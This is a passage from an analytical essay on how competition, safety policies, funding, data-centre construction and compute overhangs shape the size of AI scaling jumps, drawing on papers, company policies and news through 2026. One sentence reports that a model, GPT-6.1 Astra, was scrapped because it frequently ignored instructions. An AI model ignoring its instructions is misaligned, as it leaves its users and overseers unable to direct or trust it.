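The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (p = 0.048). This was the only significant estimate among the four regressions that included position. In the two simpler regressions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as cause and effect.

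The experiment is even weaker evidence about the size of a company's scaling jumps. Unsafe was a longer step, but it was also faster, riskier and better paid, so we can't tell which of these attracted players. They could not cover the same distance in smaller steps and learn along the way. The final prize was also much larger than the payments during the race, which is nearly the opposite of how a business that depends on monthly subscriptions earns its money. The result on imitation applies more readily to companies, since they also watch what their rivals get away with.

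### How developers' own rules have changed

A company that feared being rushed into a large jump could bind itself in advance with a rule about when to test. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also after three months of improvements from post-training and similar methods. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

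Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both limits. A model that had reached neither limit needed no further testing. If a model tested just below a danger threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company promised to pause training any other model at least as capable until that security was ready.

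Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it slightly in April. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaces the testing interval, which was measured in effective compute, with the periodic risk reports described earlier. It requires extra analyses for significantly more capable models, and also within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significant new risks.

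A calendar interval does not get shorter when progress speeds up, so the new rule depends more on Anthropic's judgment of which models are significantly more capable. The company has not attributed this change to competition.

It did blame competition for ending its pledge to pause regardless of what others do. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says that this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In place of the old pledge it makes three promises that depend on its rivals, the first two of which concern models able to automate AI research:

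- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety and delay as long as necessary to do so.
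- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises resemble the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits for its rival and both then advance only as fast as safety does. But firms in the model can see each other's progress, at least after a lag, while Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Two careful companies a few weeks apart could each decide that it has no significant lead and cannot vouch for every competitor, in which case neither would have to wait. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

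Gan's model supports only part of Anthropic's reasoning. In the model, a lone pause reduces the risk of catastrophe, but by much less than a shared one. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

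But Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, while Anthropic's warning is about what happens when the most careful one drops out. Anyone who doubts that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals has little reason to accept the warning. Even if the warning is right, the new promises bind the company least when the race is closest.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This clause could speed up a release, but it does not limit how far one model may exceed the last. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal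 controls and outside audits but, as Gan points out, does not address the pace of development.

### Which effect the release record fits

The largest known jumps in training compute, to GPT-3 and GPT-4, came when OpenAI had few close rivals. Since early 2024 several companies have been nearly level, and the lead has changed hands often and by small margins. The gaps between releases shrank as rivals closed in, but they should have grown if racing mainly led developers to skip models.

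GPT-5 is the most direct example. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI chose a smaller model because it was short of time, competition led OpenAI to release GPT-5 earlier and train it with less compute.

This timing does not prove that competition caused the smaller steps. Better post-training lets a company improve a model without a new large run, which would have made frequent releases attractive even without competition. Another hundredfold increase in compute also costs far more now than it did in 2020. And several releases can share one underlying model, so a company may go a long time between increases in scale while still releasing small improvements often.

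Large jumps do occur where the arguments for them are strongest. xAI was behind its rivals when it made a twelvefold increase for Grok 3, which brought it level with them but not far ahead. Claude Mythos Preview was a larger step inside Anthropic than the public saw in the company's ordinary releases. But Anthropic announced the model and shared it with other companies, which a firm trying to surprise its rivals would be unlikely to do.

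No public case shows a developer skipping the study of an intermediate model to beat a rival, though a list of releases would probably not reveal one. The incentive to skip would be strongest if companies believed that one particular model would settle the race, because a few months of revenue would then matter little compared with reaching that model first. This incentive has not yet been tested, since companies have so far competed for customers who can switch again next month.

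## How do funding rounds and data-centre construction set the size of the next model?

A developer can train a much larger model only once it has the money and the chips, and both tend to arrive in large amounts at long intervals. When a new cluster (a group of chips wired together to work on one model) comes online, a large step becomes possible at once. xAI took such a step with Grok 3. But investors who fear wasting their money have reason to fund growth in stages, and a developer with ten times the chips can still train one or two models of intermediate size first.

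### Why the inputs come in lumps

A company has to pay for a training run before it can sell the model. Unless it already earns enough, it must raise the money by promising investors a model it has not built yet. Each funding round takes effort to negotiate, so companies raise a lot at once and then go months without raising more.

Chips also come in batches. The thousands of chips in a large training run exchange results continually, so they usually sit in one building or campus with a very fast network. The developer can't train on a new hall of chips until its power and network work, and then the whole hall becomes available at once.

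Performance also responds to compute in a way that makes small increases hard to sell. Scores on broad tests rise roughly with the logarithm of compute:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, *b*, wherever the developer starts. Suppose *b* is 10 (an invented figure) on an index like Epoch AI's. Using 1.5 times as much compute then adds 1.8 points, and tripling it adds 4.8. A single model's score can be off by about five points either way, so a developer that uses 1.5 times as much compute may see no clear improvement, which makes a tenfold run easier to pitch to investors.

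This argument was stronger before 2024, when developers gained less from post-training on the chips they already had.

### One large run or several smaller ones

Suppose a developer's best model took 100 days to train, and its cluster then grows tenfold in one day. Repeating that run would now take 10 days, and a run using ten times as much compute would take 100. The developer can start the larger run immediately or train other models first.

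The table compares four plans, assuming that each run uses the whole cluster and that every step scales up by the same factor. The cluster's cost is $6.8 million a day, based on $10 billion of hardware spread over four years. That is about how much hardware xAI's Colossus cluster needed for its second phase, according to Epoch AI.

| Plan | Size of each step | Training days until the tenfold model | Cost of the extra days |
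|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold run only | 10x | 100 | none |
| One model in between | 3.2x | 132 | $0.2 billion |
| Two models in between | 2.2x | 168 | $0.5 billion |
| Four models in between | 1.6x | 244 | $1.0 billion |

The first intermediate model cuts the step from 10x to 3.2x and adds about a third to the training time. Each further model adds more time than the one before it and shrinks the step by less.

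Studying the intermediate model also takes time, but the cluster need not be idle meanwhile. The developer could start the tenfold run on day 32 and spend the next 30 days post-training and testing the intermediate model. It would have the results on day 62, when the tenfold run was less than a third finished, and could still stop the run. If it waited for the results before starting, the tenfold model would finish training on day 162.

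If a flaw in the method ruins a single large run, the developer loses 100 days and about $0.7 billion in chip time. An intermediate run might have exposed the flaw for a third of that time and money, but on these numbers it saves time only if the chance of such a flaw is above roughly one in three. Much smaller test runs catch many flaws at almost no cost, so a developer that cares only about wasted compute may reasonably skip the intermediate model. The better reasons to train it are that the company can sell it while the larger one is still in training, and that safety researchers can study it.

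The developer could also spend the 100 days on ten runs of the old size, each with a different method. None would use more training compute than before, but one might reveal a method that improves the model more than the extra chips would. OpenAI made a similar choice when it put its effort into post-training a smaller model for GPT-5.

### Colossus and Grok 3

xAI's Colossus is the closest real case to this example. In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that the company had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online in Memphis after 122 days of work, and that it would double the cluster within a few months, as Fortune (2024) reported. xAI built it to train Grok 3. Projects of this size more typically take one to two years.

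Training Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times as much as Grok 2. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI assumes that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and that a training run achieves about 30% of this. At that rate, training Grok 3 would take about four and a half months on 100,000 chips, or a little over two months on 200,000. xAI released the model in February 2025, between five and six months after the cluster opened, so the run probably used much of the cluster's capacity in that time. A full training run at the geometric midpoint between the two models, with about 3.5 times Grok 2's compute, would have taken another three to six weeks.

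Five months later xAI released Grok 4, with only 1.4 times the training compute of Grok 3. If hardware deliveries determine the size of steps, we would expect a big step when the cluster opens and a small one while the developer works with what it has, as happened here. But xAI was also catching up with its rivals, which would have favored a big first step anyway.

### What companies promise investors

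In 2023 Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion over two years, according to documents described in AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). It told investors that it would spend a billion dollars within 18 months on "Claude-Next", which would be ten times as capable as any existing AI. It also argued that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch.

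"Ten times as capable" has no agreed meaning, but Anthropic also estimated that the model would need around 10^25 FLOP. That was about 30 times the compute of GPT-3 and half of what Epoch AI now estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks before the pitch became public. The planned model would have been a large step for Anthropic, but it would not have raised the industry's maximum training compute.

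A company can raise money for one large jump and then deliver it as several smaller ones. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, the Claude 3 models in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, rather than spending 18 months on a single release.

The sums in 2026 are far larger. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, though it said large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of that. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. That sale and a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, raised about $117.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That equals five-sixths of what it had raised from its founding to the end of June.

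Raising money on this scale does not directly make the next model bigger. At the end of June, Anthropic still held almost $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's investor filing. It had spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. At that rate, its cash would have covered about seven years of computing.

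Funding mostly secures computing capacity for later. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. An earlier count, in UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, includes $417 billion in contracts that begin in 2026 and 2027 and last between one and 20 years. It also includes $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031. For a company with this much cash, delivery dates limit the next training run more than the timing of the funding round does.

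OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share listing in 2026 on safety grounds and said he did not want the challenges of running a newly public company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Prothom Alo reports that OpenAI may list in 2027.

A stock market listing could make scaling jumps larger or smaller. It brings in money for larger clusters, but a public company has to report its results every quarter, which makes it awkward to commit a year to one very large run. Anthropic warned its investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed."

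### A company with no products along the way

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to avoid this pressure. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that he said the company would build no products before superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Customers would then see none of the intermediate models.

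Without sales, investors have to pay for the whole climb. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* pointed out at the time that a common estimate for a cluster capable of training human-level AI was $100 billion or more. By October 2026 SSI had reportedly raised $8 billion, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

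Sutskever has since become less sure of the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He saw merit in avoiding the market's "rat race" and the difficult trade-offs it forces on companies. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. He said that reading an essay about a powerful AI does not compare with seeing one at work.

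He also said that he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and that even a company going straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. That leaves open how advanced the first release would be. SSI could release a system gradually and still surprise outsiders who had seen no intermediate models. Patel objected that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, found failures and fixed them. SSI could keep its own steps small by training and studying intermediate models privately, but it would learn little from ordinary use.

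SSI may soon face a choice like the one in the worked example. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in the company and supply new chips that should increase its training capacity tenfold, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). This could be a very large step for SSI's researchers without taking the company past the frontier. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised by then. Sutskever replied that rivals have to spread their compute across many products and customers, so the gap in research compute is smaller.

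Investors may also have limited patience. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some SSI investors were thought to be pressing for progress toward a product, and that one investor expected a first model within days.

### Why investors may prefer to grow in stages

Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI doubt that anyone will pay for a very large jump in compute. A thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Scaling up the $10 billion second phase of Colossus by that much would cost $10 trillion or more. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

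They expect investors to pay for tenfold increases one at a time rather than for a single larger leap. After each increase, the developer would release products, investors would see what those products earned, and both would decide whether to continue. If scaling stopped paying off after the first increase, they would have avoided most of the cost of the leap. Developers also have a technical reason to scale in stages, because they want to know how well a method scales before they build a huge cluster around it.

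The second part of the argument concerns lead time, the time between planning a project to build a new model and deploying it. As a developer's investment grows, it runs into constraints that take longer to overcome:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
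| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These figures imply that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. Investors wait longer to learn whether the last stage paid off, so they take longer to fund the next. In mid-2025 OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and colleagues expect the longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

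Edelman and colleagues attach several caveats. The added delay could be four months per tenfold increase, and elsewhere in the essay they estimate eight months instead of a year. Builders can sometimes move much faster, as xAI did, and can apply for permits before they have the money. A government could pay for a crash program. Investors might not need to wait for a product if better tests let them predict its revenue, and AI or robots might speed up construction. But Edelman and colleagues may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers, which would make the slowdown worse.

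The most important caveat for the size of jumps is that the argument applies to a developer's total compute. A developer could keep increasing the compute of its largest training runs 5x a year for another year or two, even while its total compute grew more slowly, by using a larger share of its chips for training.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits the argument only partly. It spent nearly four times as much on compute in the first half of the year as it had a year earlier. That is well above the 2.2x growth that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's stock of compute, though Anthropic started from a lower level. Anthropic's contracts start in stages, which resembles growth in increments. But it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi quotes. Such contracts remove some of the points at which investors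 could look at the returns and stop. Anthropic would have the chips either way, although it could use them to serve customers instead of training a larger model.

### Do longer lead times make each step larger?

If investors always pay for a tenfold increase, longer lead times slow growth without making the hardware step any larger. A tenfold increase is growth of 10x a year if it happens every year, 3.2x a year if it happens every two years, and 2.2x a year if it happens every three. The step size is G^t, where G is annual growth and *t* is the number of years between steps, so when *t* rises, G falls and the step stays at ten.

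Software keeps improving while a developer waits for a new cluster, so a longer wait could enlarge the next step in effective compute if the developer trains no models in the meantime. Suppose that a new cluster with ten times the compute arrives every three years and methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 270-fold from one cluster to the next, and a developer that trains nothing while it waits takes that growth in one step. If it instead trains one model a year, using the better methods on its old chips until the new cluster arrives, the steps are 3x, 3x and then 30x. Every annual step would be 30x if a tenfold larger cluster arrived each year, so the longer wait adds smaller steps without enlarging the largest one.

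A long lead time doesn't have to mean a long gap between deliveries, either. A company that starts building a new data centre every year eventually receives one every year, even if each takes three years to finish. Large sites also tend to open one building at a time. Anthropic has contracts with several suppliers that start in different years, which should also make its computing capacity grow more steadily.

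Some effects of data-centre construction point toward larger jumps. Every new site needs its own permits, power connection and negotiations, so a developer has reason to order more capacity at once. It also has to estimate its needs years ahead, and if it overestimates them, it could use the spare chips for one very large training run.

A developer can also avoid waiting for construction by renting a cluster someone else has built. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, according to UA.News. Where such chips are already running, the developer renting them could get a sudden increase in compute, even though the industry as a whole took years to build that capacity.

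### Large runs that disappointed

Large models that fell short give some support to Edelman and colleagues' point about uncertain returns. GPT-4.5, for example, trailed the older o1 despite its size. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after release, and steered developers to the cheaper GPT-4.1.

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. The following month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released Behemoth. It reorganized its AI work under Alexandr Wang and released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

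Behemoth was a small scaling jump, with an estimated 1.4 times the training compute of Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B. Meta said that Behemoth used 288 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each piece of text and described a training set of more than 30 trillion pieces. A standard approximation of six operations per parameter per piece gives about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. Behemoth's problems are therefore better evidence of the risks of training a very large model than of the risks of making a large jump.

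According to Gulf News, OpenAI scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, this time because it frequently ignored instructions. The next day, the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a less powerful model at a fifth of the price of OpenAI's flagship. Nothing public suggests that Astra's upgrade involved a large increase in compute.

After both of its setbacks, OpenAI turned to cheaper models, so its next step in training compute was smaller or, with GPT-5, a decrease. But a company that retreats usually keeps its chips and can try a larger run once its methods improve. The size of that later step depends partly on whether the disappointing model was studied. OpenAI finished and released GPT-4.5, so its researchers and the public could examine it, and a later model with five times the training compute would be a fivefold step from a model they already knew. If a company abandons a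 large model before studying it properly, it has paid for training at an intermediate scale, but its next larger model will still be a jump from the smaller models it studied earlier.

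## How much unused compute and know-how could feed a sudden jump?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI already had enough chips to train a model with roughly twelve times the compute of its largest known run, if it stopped serving customers and running experiments for 100 days. No company is likely to stop both for that long. Better training methods could have made the jump even larger. People call this capacity an "overhang", but they also use the word for several other things, which differ in size and in how quickly a developer could use them.

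### What people mean by overhang

The definition of overhang used so far comes from Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts). Overhang is the amount by which developers could quickly raise capability if they wanted to and were allowed to. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. An overhang of one order of magnitude means that a developer could train with ten times as much compute soon after deciding to, whether or not it currently plans to.

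Other writers have something different in mind, as the table shows.

| What lies unused | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that exists before the software to exploit it | The world already has chips for a million copies of the first human-level AI | Number of copies that existing chips could run |
| A developer's chips in other uses | A cluster that answers customers' questions could train a model instead | Largest run the chips allow, divided by the largest run so far |
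| Unspent money | Cash from a share sale | Largest run the money could buy, divided by the largest run so far |
| Methods not yet applied at full scale | A training technique that researchers have tried only on small models | Efficiency gained since the last large run |
| Unreleased capability | A finished model that only the company's staff can use | Gap between the best internal and public models, in months or test scores |

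Money, new methods and chips now used for other work all fit Stein-Perlman's definition, because each could raise the effective compute of the next model. Hardware that exists before the software that can use it mainly affects how many copies of an AI can run. Unreleased capability surprises only people outside the company, because the company has already made the jump.

### Hardware waiting for software

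The idea of a hardware overhang grew out of forecasts that cheap computers as powerful as a human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if the computers arrived when forecast but the software came later.

Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argues that human-level AI would bring a gentler change if it arrived early than if it arrived late. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first such AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little to run more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving long after it could have run such an AI. When someone finds the right method, the same budget will run many copies at once, or one much faster copy, and these could quickly improve AI further.

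The size of the overhang depends on how late the software is. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor *r* each year and the software arrives *T* years late, then

copies per budget = r^T.

If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a budget that could run one copy of an AI system could run about 1,000 copies after a 20-year delay. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a slower rate for AI chips, about 1.3x a year, which gives about 190 copies.

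Nick Bostrom used the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as one reason the transition from human-level AI to something far more powerful could be fast. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) similarly defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does.

Today's developers resemble the hardware-limited case, since they spend heavily on chips for each new generation of models. But running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on eight, so the training cluster could have run 1,250 copies. The gap widens with scale because developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the size of the model. A model three times as large therefore takes nine times as much compute to train but only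 three times as much to run, so the cluster that trained it could run three times as many copies.

Extra copies don't directly make a scaling jump larger, but if they can do AI research, they could raise *G*, the yearly growth of inputs, and so enlarge later jumps.

### Chips in other uses

Developers use most of their chips for work other than training their next flagship model. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and nearly $2 billion on running models for customers. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. These estimates rely on documents that investors saw before the year ended and on a guess about how OpenAI spreads its research costs over time.

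*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public. The last column of the table shows how much larger the final runs could have been with the whole research budget.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Possible increase |
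|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10x |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8x |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4x |

Experiments use less of each chip's capacity than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of all calculations than of spending. Spending is still the better guide to how much a final run could grow, because chips moved from experiments to a final run would also be used more fully.

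We can also estimate the overhang from the number of chips a developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's installed compute at the end of each year as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The next table shows how much computation all those chips could perform in a 100-day training run, assuming as before that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and that training achieves 30% of this.

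| End of year | H100 equivalents | Largest possible run (FLOP) | OpenAI's largest known run by then (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 13x |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 | GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 × 10^27 | GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10^26 | 12x |

On Stein-Perlman's scale, OpenAI's overhang fell from 1.1 orders of magnitude to 0.4 when it trained GPT-4.5, then returned to 1.1 as new chips arrived. The 2025 ratio could be anywhere from 8x to 15x because of Epoch AI's uncertainty about the number of chips alone. It would be lower if OpenAI trained a larger model that year without outsiders knowing.

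These ratios are upper limits. OpenAI rents its chips from several cloud companies, and a single run across all their sites would be much harder than one on a single campus. About half of its compute in 2025 served customers, and OpenAI would lose them if it stopped serving them. Using only the research half would lower the 2025 ratio to about 6x, and even that would mean stopping the experiments that show how to train a larger model well. Anthropic had a similar split in 2025, with $4.1 billion for training models and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about $2.7 billion for inference.

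A developer can also shift chips to training gradually. If training runs keep growing 5x a year while total compute grows 2.2x, as Epoch AI thought possible for a year or two, the share of compute going to the largest runs must grow about 2.3-fold each year (5/2.2). A share that starts at 10% of the research budget would reach 23% after one year, 52% after two, and 100% before the end of the third. After that, training runs could grow no faster than total compute.

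OpenAI has not yet needed to do this. The 2.2x figure describes its spending, and a dollar buys more computing power each year. OpenAI's installed compute, measured in H100 equivalents, grew about 4.5x during 2025. Its research spending also rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, while the final training run for its flagship model shrank with GPT-5.

### Money

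Stein-Perlman asks whether a leading developer could quickly train a model with 10^28 FLOP if it wanted to. That is 26 times the compute of GPT-4.5. At $2 an hour for an H100, a typical rental price in Epoch AI's estimates, the run would cost about $19 billion. Anthropic's cash at the end of June 2026 would have paid for seven such runs.

The chips are harder to find. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 3.9 million H100s, more than twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That is 63% of the combined chips that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Money therefore adds little to the overhang until new data centres open, unless a developer can rent chips that someone else is already running.

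Even with enough money and chips, a developer might waste much of a very large run. Stein-Perlman describes one extreme in which money converts efficiently into compute and compute into capability, and another in which a run far larger than any before it gains almost nothing from the extra spending. He expects the truth to lie in between, partly because a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. If he is right, the developers who would gain most from skipping an intermediate scale are also less likely to get their money's worth.

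### Methods not yet applied at full scale

An algorithmic overhang builds up when researchers find better methods between one large training run and the next. If methods become *a* times as efficient each year, the unused gain after *t* years is a^t. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of *a* that range from 3 to 60. At those rates, six months of unapplied methods would multiply effective compute by 1.7 to 7.7. Even at the lowest estimate, better methods deliver a threefold gain in one year, while cheaper chips take about four years to do the same.

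As explained earlier, the top of the range may overstate how fast the most advanced models improve.

GPT-5 shows how unused methods and unused chips can combine. OpenAI had not applied its newer post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and doing so would have been a step of roughly 6x from GPT-5. A 100-day run on all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have been a step of 68x, the same ratio as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This assumes the methods work equally well at the larger scale. Later models may already have used up some of the gain.

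### Can methods improve without large runs?

Researchers can test many ideas on small models, but some ideas pay off mainly on large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, they came to about 8x rather than the 22x expected from multiplying them. Adding improvements from other studies still left the total below 100x at small scale.

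Gundlach and colleagues express an efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C), where a new method using C/f(C) operations matches the old method using C. For most improvements they tested, *f* stayed about the same as models grew. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8x to 29x over the range of their experiments and, by extrapolation, to 77x at 2017 compute levels.

An extrapolation to 2023 can account for a gain of 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose value grows with compute. Switching to the Transformer contributes 352x, and better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it trains on contributes a further 3.7x.

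These results suggest that methods would improve much more slowly if researchers could never use large models. A gain of 100x over eleven years is only about 1.5x a year, compared with 2.5x a year for the full 22,000x. But they also suggest that a method can be worth much more in its first large run than in small tests. Between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If another method's advantage grew at the same rate, a test at a thousandth of the final scale would understate it about 18-fold.

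The Transformer is an extreme case. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 involve a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the Transformer gave a gain of only about 7x, or a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. By the paper's own account, that estimate may be too low if the design also makes it easier to use more compute.

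Methods that work in small experiments can also fail at full scale. The better balance between model size and text replaced a 2020 rule that favored larger models with relatively less text. Later researchers traced the rule's error partly to the small size of the models behind it. A developer that relied on small runs alone could build up a stock of methods and then find that some don't work in a large run.

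Barnett provides the best evidence that discovering new methods can take little compute. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original research took. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half would also have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways to get the same result. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. This small project produced the method whose value grew most with scale, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

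Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it was worth 1% or 100x. He counts only the published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop new innovations is also growing by about 2.5x a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, still far less than a frontier training run.

It is less clear whether researchers deprived of compute would find methods faster. Barnett thinks they might run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for improvements that need less compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also predicts that progress would continue if the world's compute suddenly stopped growing, because some improvements help at every scale. It cites DeepSeek-V3, whose developers came close to the frontier despite limits on the chips they could buy.

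Stein-Perlman doubts that a limit on training runs would speed up work on methods. The staff who scale up models may not be able to switch easily to that work, and he sees no sign that it lacks money. He also asks why developers haven't already made faster progress on methods if they could have.

A standard economic formula shows how both views could be partly right. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a model in which research needs both labor and compute, and neither can fully replace the other. With equal weights, which roughly reproduce Forethought's result, the pace of progress is

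[½L^(−0.2) + ½K^(−0.2)]^(−5),

where *L* is research labor and *K* is compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. With today's compute, even unlimited labor could speed up progress only about 30-fold. With today's labor and a tenth of the compute, progress would slow to about 28% of its current pace. Methods would still accumulate, but at a much lower rate. The value −0.2 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it well for frontier AI research.

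### Capability that a company has not released

Unreleased capability is the overhang that could surprise the public fastest, because a company can release a finished model at once. Its size depends on how long companies hold models back. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably finished the main training run for GPT-4.5 in September 2024, five months before its release. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 12 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, so a five-month delay at the frontier corresponds to about five points. That is more than twice the average gain when the lead changes.

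A model can also stop being a surprise before its release if a better one comes out first. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the public had already been using o1, which scored higher, for twelve weeks. Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of a real gap with public models, since Anthropic's next two public models did not surpass it.

### OpenAI's argument for moving early

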